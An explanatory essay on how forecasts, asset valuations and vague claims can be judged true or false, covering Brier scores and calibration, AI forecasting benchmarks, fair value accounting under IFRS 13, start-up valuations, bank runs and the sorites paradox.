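In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed grading weather forecasts by their squared error. If a forecaster states the probability q, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is

(q − o)².

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who states a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25. Brier's original formula also added the squared error of the probability that the event would not happen, which doubles these figures, so readers who compare published Brier scores should check which version was used.

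A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real credence. To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster's real credence is p but they state q. They expect the event to happen with probability p, so their expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot control p(1 − p), which comes from their own uncertainty about the event. The other term, (q − p)², is zero if they state their real credence and positive otherwise, so they minimize their expected score only by stating that credence.

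If a forecaster's real credence is 0.7 and the penalty is the squared error, stating 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Stating 1, a flat "true", adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and raises the expected penalty to 0.30. Understating the credence as 0.5 or overstating it as 0.9 raises it to 0.25.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the unsquared distance between q and o. The forecaster with a credence of 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so the rule rewards them for claiming a certainty they do not have. A rule that marks every forecast on the correct side of 0.5 as "right" gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or to be exact.

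Even a proper rule rewards honesty only if forecasters care about their average score. In a contest where only the best score wins a prize, ten people might all have a credence of 0.7. If nine state 0.7 and the tenth states 1, the tenth wins outright with probability 0.7, despite having the worst expected penalty. Tournament organisers can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by paying in proportion to points and by asking many questions.

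### One forecast and many

When a good forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about three in ten of them should fail to happen. So if the forecaster gives a sea battle a 70 per cent chance and none takes place, that does not prove the forecast wrong, though people will say it was. A battle would not have proved it right either, since a battle would also be compatible with a forecast of 40 or 95 per cent.

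The outcome is still weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster said 0.7 and another said 0.4. If the event happens, the odds that the first had the better estimate rise by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75. If it doesn't, they fall by half, since 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. A very confident forecaster risks a larger drop. If the first had said 0.99 and the second 0.7, the odds would fall by a factor of 30 when the event didn't happen.

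Testing a forecaster well takes many forecasts. Calibration is the match between stated credence and how often the events happen. To check it, one can collect all the forecasts of about 70 per cent, for example, and count how many of the events happened. With 100 independent events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see between 61 and 79 of them happen about 95 per cent of the time. A count of 65 is within that range, but a count of 50 would be a sign of overconfidence. With only ten events, it would not be unusual for just five to happen.

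Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If it rains on half the days of the year, a forecaster who says "50 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody when to take an umbrella. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. (Forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its outcome is known, which is a different use of the word.)

The average Brier score over many forecasts combines both. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages give larger groups more weight. If b is the overall share of events that happened, then

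average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b).

The last term depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen. Suppose four forecasters each forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. Ana gives every event the same probability. The other three sort the events into the same two groups of 50, with 40 events happening in the first group and 10 in the second, but assign different probabilities to the groups.

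| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 1 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Dev | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Cleo is overconfident and Dev is too timid, but they get the same score. Both could match Ben just by changing their probabilities, while Ana would have to learn which events are more likely. A single average doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to publish calibration and resolution next to it.

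Resolution, or telling what will happen from what won't, usually gets harder the further away an event is. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, could do this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

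### How well language models forecast

Developers now give language models the same forecasting tests as people. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) test models on *ForecastBench*, an automatically generated set of 1,000 questions that they regularly replace with new ones. The answers are unknown when a model submits its forecasts. To compare the models with people, they also gave a random sample of 200 questions to expert forecasters and members of the public.

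In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that human forecasters were still outperforming AI models on its benchmark, FutureEval. It projected that AI would overtake the Metaculus community by April 2026 and its selected professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

The gap on ForecastBench closed before that second date. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable.

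Two forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally accurate. Suppose the difference between their Brier penalties has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one question to the next. Over 200 questions, the average difference then has a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √200, or about 0.014, so a real gap of 0.02, half the gap between Ben and Cleo, could easily go unnoticed. The comparison still rules out the large human lead that many people expected to last.

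On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants forecast a wide variety of events, and other AIs finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places.

Winning one cup is weaker evidence than a steady record, because luck helps decide who comes first among hundreds of entrants. The start-up Preseen's AI came third in the spring cup but missed the top five in the summer cup. Telling the Future, whose author has worked with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Three AIs finishing in the top five is harder to attribute to luck than a single win, though AIs that read the same news and run on similar models may well get lucky at the same time.

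Most of the leading AI forecasting systems combine language models from several firms, which research parts of a question and debate the answer. Some systems also use paywalled data. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these specialised systems. According to Telling the Future, AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The same article lists faults that AI shares with human forecasters, including overconfidence and mistakes in applying probability.

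### What can make a forecaster look too good

If a model had access to the outcome, its answer isn't a forecast. This is a particular danger in backtests, in which developers give a model old data and ask it to predict events that have since happened. The training data may include text written after the event, or the search tool may return an article updated later. Suppose a system's real average Brier score is 0.16, but it had access to the answers to a tenth of the questions and scores a perfect 0 on those. Its average falls to 0.144, which looks like a sizeable gain in skill.

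Backtests are still useful because developers can rerun a system on the same past questions to see which changes improve it, which they can't do with a person who remembers the answers. But a version chosen for its score on old questions will tend to do less well on new ones. ForecastBench avoids leaked answers by using only questions about events that have not happened yet, but scoring then has to wait for the outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) instead uses a simulated world, where the outcomes are not in the news.

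Easy questions can also produce impressive scores, even without a leak. If only 5 in 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 0.05 every time gets an average Brier score of 0.0475. That is far better than Ben's 0.16, although this forecaster is no better than Ana at telling one event from another. Raw scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. A fairer test gives every forecaster the same questions, or compares each score with the score from always forecasting the overall frequency.

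Success on some benchmark questions may also fail to carry over to the forecasts people need, such as those about wars or elections. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about the ratings of professional chess players, and a Metaculus benchmark for AI for including questions about podcast rankings.

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, so a system that can look up the current price could match the market's accuracy by repeating that price. Betting against the market is a stricter test in this respect, because copying the price earns nothing. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, the company whose AI finished fifth in the summer cup, had made about 6 per cent since June on $100,000 by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, but a few months of modest profit don't prove much. One of Preseen's developers turned $35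 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and such an extreme result attracts attention partly because thousands of other bettors were less lucky.

Many questions can also depend on the same event. If 50 questions are about oil prices, shipping and inflation during one war, an early ceasefire may decide most of them, and a forecaster who happened to expect it will look skilful on all of those. A margin of error calculated as if the 50 questions were independent will then be much too narrow.

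These tests mostly cover plain questions about whether something will happen, but policymakers often want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that the systems did significantly worse than on plain ones. A year later, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

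Conditional forecasts are also harder to grade. If the party loses, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with, and a prediction market has to return the bets. Even an accurate pair of forecasts may not answer the policymaker's question. A 30 per cent chance of a crash if the party wins and a 20 per cent chance if it loses could mean that its policies cause crashes, or that voters turn to it when the economy is already in trouble.

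## What makes an asset valuation correct?

A company has a price only because buyers and sellers agree on one, whereas rain doesn't depend on what forecasters agree on. Agreement is nearly enough to make some claims about value correct, but far from enough for others. The sentence "OpenAI is worth $852 billion" can express either kind of claim.

### Facts that depend on agreement

The philosopher John Searle called a fact institutional if it holds only because people accept something, and brute if it would hold anyway. It is a brute fact that a ten-euro note is made of cotton fibre, and an institutional fact that it is worth ten euros. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle argued that institutional facts come from rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, paper printed on the authority of the European Central Bank (X) counts as money (Y) in the euro area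 (C).

A fact can depend on social agreement without being a matter of opinion. Money is subjective in the sense that it could not exist without people's attitudes, but anyone can check whether a particular note is genuine. A forgery is still a forgery if it fools every shopkeeper, and a genuine note that falls behind the printing press is money even if nobody ever sees it. The rule for what counts as money depends on people accepting it, but whether a particular note meets that rule depends on the note's history.

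The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks that the formula "counts as" explains less than Searle supposed. In *Understanding Institutions* (2016), he treats an institution as a set of rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do. "This paper counts as money" sums up instructions such as "accept this paper in payment", and "money" is a convenient name for the pattern of behaviour. On this view, a whole society can be wrong about its institutions. Everyone might believe that their notes are money because gold backs them, when the notes circulate only because people expect others to accept them. A defender of Searle can reply that the name also gives people rights and duties, which a pattern of behaviour alone would not.

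An advantage of Guala's account is that it explains why prices lapse. A price holds because people will trade at it, and when they stop, quoting the old price doesn't preserve it.

People can make paper into money by agreeing to accept it, but they can't make borrowers repay a bank's loans by agreeing that they will. If a lender lets a struggling borrower add this year's interest to its debt, their agreement makes it true that the borrower is up to date with its payments. But it doesn't give the borrower more cash or make repayment more likely.

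### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says a company is worth $852 billion may be making any of four claims, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

| Claim | What makes it true | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Investors agreed a deal that valued the company at $852 billion | The signed terms | The deal never closed, or its terms imply another figure |
| The company's current market price is $852 billion | What buyers are paying now | Shares now change hands at another price, or not at all |
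| The fair value of its shares adds up to $852 billion | What buyers would pay in an orderly sale on the stated date | The valuer ignored a market price, or used assumptions that buyers would not share |
| The company is intrinsically worth $852 billion | The cash it will produce for its owners, discounted for delay and risk | The cash falls far short, or the evidence never supported the forecast |

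A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, an investor may accurately report the price paid for a company and still think the company is worth half as much.

The deal price of 31 March includes all the new money, even the $35 billion that Amazon had promised only on conditions. If Amazon never pays that $35 billion, the same price per share gives a total of $817 billion.

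The latest round valued the company at $1.25 trillion. The first $11 billion is less than 1 per cent of that valuation, so a small group of buyers set a price that reporters then applied to the whole company. Their payment is good evidence of what they would give for a small stake, but weaker evidence of what anyone would pay for the rest.

### The price in a sale that did not happen

Companies and funds must value assets they don't plan to sell, so accounting rules base the value on what a sale would bring. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* (IFRS 13), which applies in most countries outside the United States, defines fair value as the price a holder would receive for an asset "in an orderly transaction between market participants at the measurement date". In this hypothetical sale, the buyers are independent, well informed and not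 forced to buy, and the seller has had the usual time to market the asset.

An asset's fair value doesn't depend on its owner's plans. A firm that buys a patent only to keep competitors from using it must still value it at what other firms would pay to put it to its best use. Fair value also differs in principle from the price the owner paid, though the two are often equal on the day of purchase. IFRS 13 lists cases where they may not be, such as a deal between related parties, a sale by someone in financial trouble, or a payment that also covers unstated rights. For example, an investor that sells chips or computing power to a start-up might accept a high share price because it expects to get the money back as orders. Its payment would then overstate what the shares alone are worth.

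A valuer needs evidence about the imagined sale, and IFRS 13 sorts this evidence into three levels. Level 1 inputs are quoted prices in an active market for the identical asset. With a few exceptions, a company that has such a price must use it unadjusted. A fund that holds ten million listed shares multiplies the quoted price by ten million, even if selling them all at once would push the price down. Its Level 1 valuation may therefore be correct under the rules but higher than the amount the fund could get by selling all the shares that day.

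Level 2 inputs are other observable data, such as prices of similar assets, prices in markets with little trading, and interest rates. In the standard's example, one contract will pay 1,200 in a year unless the debtor defaults, and it trades at 1,083, so buyers are demanding a return of 1,200 ÷ 1,083 − 1, or 10.8 per cent. A comparable contract that promises 800 in a year but has not been traded can be valued using the same rate, which gives 800 ÷ 1.108, or 722.

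Level 3 inputs are unobservable, for instance a company's own forecast of its sales. The aim does not change, since the valuer is still estimating what buyers would pay on that date, including whatever they would knock off for risk. Shares in a private company such as OpenAI will usually end up here. If the price of a recent deal was fair value, the valuer adjusts the model until it gives that price on the day of the deal, then updates it as markets move. (Accountants call this adjustment calibration, which is not the forecasters' sense of the word.)

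The American standard, ASC 820, uses the same three levels, and Deloitte's *10.5 Fair Value Hierarchy* reproduces its text. Both standards place the whole valuation at the lowest level of any input that significantly affects it. Suppose a valuer starts from an observable price and takes off a large discount because the holder can't sell the shares for two years. If no market data support that discount, the whole valuation is Level 3.

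The levels therefore grade the evidence for a figure, much as "verified" and "probable" do, but they don't give the chance that the figure is right. A Level 3 estimate can match the price that buyers would have paid. A company can also go bankrupt the month after its shares were valued at a genuine Level 1 price.

### What a small change in the inputs does

Suppose an asset will pay 100 next year, and each later payment will be larger than the last by a growth rate g. A buyer discounts the future at a rate r, which covers both the wait and the risk. The value today is

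100 ÷ (1 + r) + 100(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)² + 100(1 + g)² ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

If r is greater than g, this endless sum comes to 100 ÷ (r − g). At a discount rate of 9 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, the asset is worth 100 ÷ 0.06, or 1,667. At 8 and 4 per cent, it is worth 100 ÷ 0.04, or 2,500. These one-point changes raise the value by half because they narrow the gap between the two rates from six percentage points to four.

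Auditors ignore errors too small to affect a reader's decisions, and they call the threshold materiality. A common rule of thumb sets it at 5 per cent of profit before tax, which is 20 if the owner of this asset makes a profit of 400. Cutting the discount rate from 9 to 8.9 per cent raises the value by 28, which is above the threshold, yet few valuers would claim to know the right rate that precisely.

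Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme estimation uncertainty in fair value estimates*, looked for this effect in the published accounts of real companies. They changed the inputs within a reasonable range, and the largest effect they found was 50 times typical materiality, according to Hermanson, Kerler and Rojas (2017), in *An Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions Related to Fair Value Estimates*. An auditor who finds such an estimate reasonable can't mean that it is accurate to within the threshold that applies to the rest of the accounts. Hermanson and colleagues surveyed 37 auditors, who rated Level 3 estimates the hardest to audit. Their greatest difficulty with fair values in general was knowing when they had done enough work.

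When a wide range of valuations is defensible, valuers can choose a convenient one. *How Does Accountability and Role Drive Valuation Specialists' Determination of Fair Value?* reports interviews with 20 senior valuation specialists at accounting firms, who prepare estimates for some companies and check other companies' estimates for auditors. They described using the leeway in fair values to support figures that managers preferred. When they were checking a company's figure and thought it looked wrong, some tried other methods or inputs until the difference was no longer material, while others refused to hand over a report that departed from their own calculation. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is, but readers of the published accounts couldn't see it happening.

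IFRS 13 limits the leeway by making valuers prefer observable inputs. That sounds like an obvious safeguard, but Kronenberger, Kronenberger and Waldner (2022), in *Trade-offs in the Design of Fair Value Standards*, show that it can backfire. In their mathematical model, a manager gains from a higher share price and pays a cost for departing from the rules, and

expected exaggeration = (manager's stake in the share price × investors' reaction to the report) ÷ (2 × cost of exaggerating).

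The choice of inputs matters because it changes how strongly investors react to the report. When governance is moderately strong and the asset's value is very uncertain, a rule that favoured unobservable inputs could produce less exaggeration and more informative reports. The model has one asset and perfectly rational investors, so it proves that the safeguard can fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

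### One loan, two marks

These problems are unusually clear in private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, because several funds often hold parts of the same loan. The loan rarely trades, so each fund estimates the value of its part, called a mark.

Suppose a loan pays 10 a year for three years and returns 100 at the end of the third. One fund discounts the payments at 10 per cent and values the loan at 100. Another thinks buyers would demand 15 per cent from this borrower, and values it at 88.6. The contract, the borrower and the date are the same, and the funds' auditors may accept both figures.

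Since both funds are estimating a sale price, at least one is usually wrong. Both could be right if the price differs between the markets they have access to, which IFRS 13 allows to be different. The disagreement doesn't show which fund is wrong. A fund that charges fees on the value of its assets has a reason to prefer 100, but the other fund may be too pessimistic.

Comparing different funds' marks for the same asset is still a useful check that an auditor of a single fund can't make. But agreement between the funds would mean little if their marks came from the same source. According to Compliance Week, in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, outside pricing services used their own models to value securities that hardly traded, and both managers and auditors accepted the results too readily.

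Wilson (2008), in *Some Fair Values are Fairer than Others*, uses collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities whose payments come from a pool of loans or bonds, to show how events can widen the spread of estimates. In 2006 identical CDOs traded widely, so experts would have given almost the same fair values. By October 2008 the market had mostly disappeared and experts had to rely on their own assumptions. Wilson concludes that the 2006 values deserved much more trust. They did as estimates of a sale price, but many were disastrous as guides to whether the underlying loans would be repaid, because the buyers who agreed on the price had all made the same mistake.

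### How a start-up gets its headline valuation

Journalists usually value a start-up by multiplying the price of its newest shares by the total number of shares. This would be correct if all the shares were alike, but new investors often receive preferred shares with protections that older shares lack. One common protection is that these investors get their money back before holders of ordinary shares receive anything.

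Suppose a company with nine million ordinary shares sells one million preferred shares at $100 each. Its headline valuation is ten million times $100, or $1 billion. Ignoring discounting, the company is equally likely to be sold later for $1.5 billion or $50 million. If it sells for $1.5 billion, the preferred investors convert to ordinary shares and everyone gets $150 a share. If it sells for $50 million, the preferred investors are owed $100 million, so they take the whole amount, or $50 a share, and the ordinary shareholders get nothing.

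A preferred share is then worth (150 + 50) ÷ 2 = $100, which is what the investors paid. An ordinary share is worth (150 + 0) ÷ 2 = $75. Together, the shares are worth $100 million + $675 million = $775 million, so the headline overstates the company's value by 29 per cent. The error comes entirely from applying the price the new investors paid to shares they didn't buy.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this error in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and took the rights of each class of share from legal filings. They modelled the many ways a company's value might change before it was sold, listed or failed, and calculated what each class would receive. They then solved for the total company value at which the newest shares were worth what investors had paid.

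Reported valuations were on average 48 per cent above the model's values, and 14 companies' valuations were more than double them. Using the model's values, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. Some investors had strong protections. For example, the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 in 2014 with a promise of a 20 per cent return if it listed. When it listed a year later at $9, it had to give those investors extra shares.

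Gornall and Strebulaev's figures are estimates, because they had to assume how much a company's value fluctuates and how long it takes to reach a sale or listing. They also assumed that new investors paid a fair price for their shares. If investors in general were too optimistic, the true overstatement was larger than 48 per cent.

Their average can't be subtracted from OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, because the size of the correction depends on what the newest investors were promised and how likely that promise is to matter. In the invented company, the whole gap comes from the bad case. If a sale for less than the investors put in is very unlikely, the right to be repaid first is worth little, and the headline figure is close to the combined value of the shares.

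### Are valuations only forecasts?

A sceptic could say that this precision is misplaced, because an asset is worth the cash it will bring in and nobody knows how much that will be. On this view, every valuation is a forecast that is neither right nor wrong until the cash arrives.

The objection fails for deal prices, which are recorded, and for current market prices, which people can look up. It also misdescribes fair value, which is the price buyers would have paid in an imagined sale on the measurement date, with the information they had then. If a fund values a building at 10 million in December and sells it for 7 million in June, after interest rates have jumped, the December valuation may have been correct.

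Fair value has a different weakness because it estimates the price of a sale that never took place. The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, defines an accounting estimate as an approximation of an amount of money "in the absence of a precise means of measurement". An auditor quoted by Compliance Week says that estimates are always wrong, and that auditors can only decide whether they are reasonable. He is right about single figures. Real buyers might have paid anything from 9.5 to 10.5 million for the building, depending on who they were and how well they bargained, so there may be no fact about December that makes exactly 10 million the correct price. A valuation of "between 9 and 11 million" could still be true, though, and one of 20 million would have been false.

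Wilson similarly concludes that a reader should ask how wide a range surrounds a reported value. He also rejects the idea that calculating future cash reveals an asset's "true" value. A patent may be worth far more to Intel, which uses it, than to any firm that might buy it, so the result depends on whether the calculation is for Intel or for a buyer. Even experts who value the same asset for the same purpose disagree, because their expectations differ.

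Experts disagree about next year's rainfall even though there will be a right answer, so disagreement about an asset's value doesn't show that there isn't one. The discount rate is a stronger reason to doubt that there is. Suppose two analysts predict the same payments for the next 30 years, but one discounts them at 8 per cent and the other at 9, so they reach different values. Even if every payment arrives as predicted, nobody can tell from the payments which analyst was right. A market price can be used to infer the rate that buyers demanded. Without one, intrinsic worth depends partly on how much a particular owner minds waiting and taking risks. An intrinsic valuation therefore combines a forecast of payments with a discount rate that no future event will confirm or refute.

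Valuers can still build a record of their accuracy. *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) proposes that managers disclose how accurate their past estimates were and how uncertain their current ones are. A fund could compare its last valuation of each asset it sold with the price it received soon afterwards. If 50 assets sold in a steady market for an average of 10 per cent less than their valuations, the valuations were too high. The comparison would make a fund's valuations look more accurate than they were if it sold its best assets and kept the doubtful ones.

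### When belief changes the fact

A forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, because the bank lends out most of its deposits and can't call all the loans back at once if depositors rush to withdraw. This is an exception to forecasters' usual assumption that the event doesn't depend on the forecast. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of the problem in 1983.

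A bank owes 100 depositors $1 million each. Its loans will bring in $110 million next year, but if it had to sell them all today it would get only $80 million. If 26 depositors withdraw, the bank sells 32.5 per cent of its loans. The rest will bring in $74.25 million, enough to pay the remaining 74 depositors. If one more depositor withdraws, the remaining loans will bring in about $72.9 million, less than the $73 million the bank will still owe.

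A depositor who expects few others to withdraw should leave their money in the bank, and one who expects a rush should withdraw too. Either belief comes true if enough depositors hold it. When they expect a rush, their withdrawals force the bank to sell good loans at a bad price, and the losses cause it to fail. "This bank will fail" is not an institutional fact of Searle's kind, because nobody accepts a rule that the bank counts as failed.

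Most real runs have some other cause as well. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning. The bank had bought long-term bonds before interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity had a fair value about $15 billion below their balance-sheet value, and its capital was only about $16 billion. Accounting rules allowed the bank to carry these bonds at cost and give their fair value in a note, so its balance sheet showed ample capital even though it had almost none at fair value. Depositors were reacting to a real loss, but their withdrawals forced the bank to take that loss at once.

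Investors' beliefs can also support a price in a milder way. A start-up with a high valuation can pay for staff and acquisitions with fewer of its shares, which may help it earn the profits that investors expected. The effect is limited because customers still have to buy the product.

A published forecast can also help cause what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing unless its depositors run. They ignore any published chance of failure below 20 per cent, but all of them run at anything higher, and the bank is then certain to fail. An agency would be accurate if it published 5 per cent or 100 per cent, but not if it published 30 per cent. If it published 100 per cent, even a proper scoring rule would give it a perfect score for a failure it had caused.

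## When does a claim have no definite answer?

A published forecast that a bank will fail may help cause the failure, but a year later anyone can check whether the bank failed. Some claims remain unsettled even when the facts are known. The doctor who wrote "The patients improved" already had the results for all five patients, yet readers still hesitate to call the sentence true or false.

Complete information about the world would settle a claim whose answer is merely unknown, but not one that has no definite answer. For example, it would settle whether a jar holds an even number of rice grains, because it would include the count. It might not settle whether the same grains would make a heap if someone tipped them onto a table, because a person could know the position of every grain and still not know whether "heap" is the right word.

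For forecasts, the information has to include what happens later. Otherwise the test would class a forecast of next year's weather with the heap, as a claim with no definite answer, even though we can settle the forecast by waiting.

The word "vague" can obscure the difference between a claim whose answer is unknown and one that has no definite answer. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, points out that in its broadest sense the word covers uncertainty, as when someone has a vague memory of a trip. A diary might settle what happened on the trip. Philosophers usually keep "vague" for words with borderline cases, such as "heap", and a record of the facts would not settle whether a borderline case is a heap.

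### Disputes about the test

People may give up on a question too early because they don't know all the methods that could answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin. Some became solvable when detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Similarly, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, although the question of where it begins can sound unanswerable.

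Nobody can say what an investigator of the smallest possible heap should look for, so we can reasonably close that inquiry by appealing to the meaning of "heap". The philosopher Israel Scheffler went too far when he concluded that nobody should ever close an inquiry this way. It is still reasonable to ask anyone who calls a claim indeterminate which word or missing detail makes it so.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a competent speaker ever has to accept that a case is borderline. Diana Raffman points to evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, and Crispin Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases. An opposing argument is that a pupil who thinks "noonish" means "within ten minutes of noon" has not learned the word.

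The most serious disagreement is about what counts as information about the world. If "heap" has an exact cut-off that nobody can discover, complete information would include it, and the claim about the grains is unknown rather than indeterminate. The test can't show whether such cut-offs exist, but it still helps us decide whether to look for more evidence, because even people who believe in hidden cut-offs agree that recounting the grains won't reveal one.

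### Where indeterminacy comes from

Vague words are the best-known reason a claim has no definite answer. Crimmins (2005), in *Is it possible for a statement to be partially true*, gives the example "Monterey is in Northern California", which seems neither quite true nor quite false. Measuring the city's position to the centimetre would not settle the question, because nobody has decided exactly where Northern California ends.

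Vagueness differs from ambiguity, which the speaker can clear up. "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person, and a speaker can say which she meant. But she can't make "child" mean exactly "person under 18" just by intending it. A lawmaker who writes that definition into a statute gives the word a new, exact use for a special purpose.

Plural statements about mixed groups, such as the doctor's, are a second source of indeterminacy. "The patients improved" is true if every patient improved, false if none did, and neither if only some did. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern, which linguists call homogeneity. Adding "all" removes the middle case, so "All the patients improved" is false if only some did.

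| Sentence | All five improved | Three of five improved | None improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients improved | True | Neither | False |
| The patients didn't improve | False | Neither | True |
| All the patients improved | True | False | False |
| Not all the patients improved | False | True | True |

Nakshbandi and colleagues use such sentences to test language models. They label the middle cases "Neither" rather than "Unknown" because the reader already has all the results.

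A defender of bivalence, the view that every claim is either true or false, can read the table differently. Perhaps "The patients improved" means that all of them did and "The patients didn't improve" means that none did. Both sentences are then false when only some patients improved, so neither lacks a truth value. In a 2015 experiment, Tieu and colleagues classed 23 of 25 adults as rejecting both sentences, but this doesn't settle the matter, because people who can only accept or reject a sentence will reject it whether they think it is false or neither true nor false.

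In the same year, Križ and Chemla gave adults a third answer to choose from, and they often judged both sentences neither completely true nor completely false. This favours a gap, though some people may also call a false sentence "not completely true" when it is close to the truth.

Linguists explain the gap in at least three ways. Some think "The patients improved" presupposes that the patients all fared alike. Others think it can mean either "some of the patients" or "all of the patients" improved, and is true only if both readings are true. On a third account, it literally means "some", and listeners strengthen it to "all". All three accounts have to allow for exceptions, since a reader may well accept the sentence when 99 of 100 patients improved. Nobody can say exactly how many exceptions are too many, so the boundaries of the gap are vague.

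A claim can also lack an answer because it takes something false for granted. Bertrand Russell's example in *On Denoting* (1905) was "The present King of France is bald". France has no king. Russell thought the sentence false because it combines three claims: that France has a king, that it has only one, and that he is bald. "The present King of France is not bald" has two readings. If it means that there is such a king and he has hair, it is also false. If it means only that Russell's three claims are not all true, it is true, so bivalence still holds.

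P. F. Strawson argued in *On Referring* (1950) that a person who says "The king of France is wise" assumes that France has a king rather than claiming it does. A listener would sooner answer "But France has no king" than "That's false". Strawson thought that the question of whether such a remark is true or false does not arise.

Russell's defenders can point to a remark like "Yesterday's visitors to the exhibition included the King of France", which most people would call false. Strawson later replied that such a remark is about the exhibition, so we can check it against the list of visitors. The verdict then depends on what the conversation is about. Russell's account avoids this complication, but Strawson's better explains why people balk at the original sentence.

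Other sentences leave out a detail such as a place or date. "January is a summer month" is true of Melbourne and false of Oslo. Complete information about both cities' weather does not settle whether the sentence is true, but naming the city does. A defender of bivalence can say that the sentence expresses no complete claim until someone supplies the place, so there is nothing yet to be true or false. Adding the missing detail does not always produce a definite answer. "Sam is tall" needs a comparison group, but "tall for a jockey" still has borderline cases.

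### One grain at a time

Vague words also give rise to an argument that seems to prove something absurd.

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, two grains don't.
3. If two grains don't make a heap, three don't.
4. The steps continue in this way up to "If 999,999 grains don't make a heap, a million don't."
5. So a million grains don't make a heap.

This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek *soros*, a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that people usually credit it to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. The argument has 999,999 "if" premises, and each looks true because a single grain seems too small to matter. It also runs backwards, so if a million grains make a heap and taking one away never matters, a single grain makes a heap. Dorothy Edgington found the same reasoning in everyday life, as when a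 dieter doesn't care about the difference one chocolate will make.

The obvious reply is that one grain must matter somewhere. In classical logic, this means that some exact number of grains does not make a heap, although one more would. If 29 grains don't make a heap and 30 do, removing one grain from a heap of 30 leaves no heap. Most people find this about as hard to believe as the argument's conclusion.

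Some philosophers change the logic, for instance by giving borderline claims truth values between true and false. Supervaluationists and epistemicists both keep "p or not p", but disagree about whether one of the halves has to be true.

### Supervaluationism

Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) applied Thomason's technique for forecasts to vague words. A word like "heap" has many acceptable exact meanings. Fine counted a claim as true if it is true on all of these meanings, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise.

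Suppose for simplicity that "heap" has only three acceptable exact meanings, which set the smallest heap at 20, 30 or 40 grains. The table shows the consequences.

| Claim | Smallest heap is 20 | Smallest heap is 30 | Smallest heap is 40 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 grains make a heap | True | False | False | Neither |
| 25 grains do not make a heap | False | True | True | Neither |
| 25 grains make a heap or they do not | True | True | True | True |
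| 25 grains make a heap and they do not | False | False | False | False |
| If 25 grains make a heap, so do 26 | True | True | True | True |
| If 29 grains do not make a heap, neither do 30 | True | False | True | Neither |
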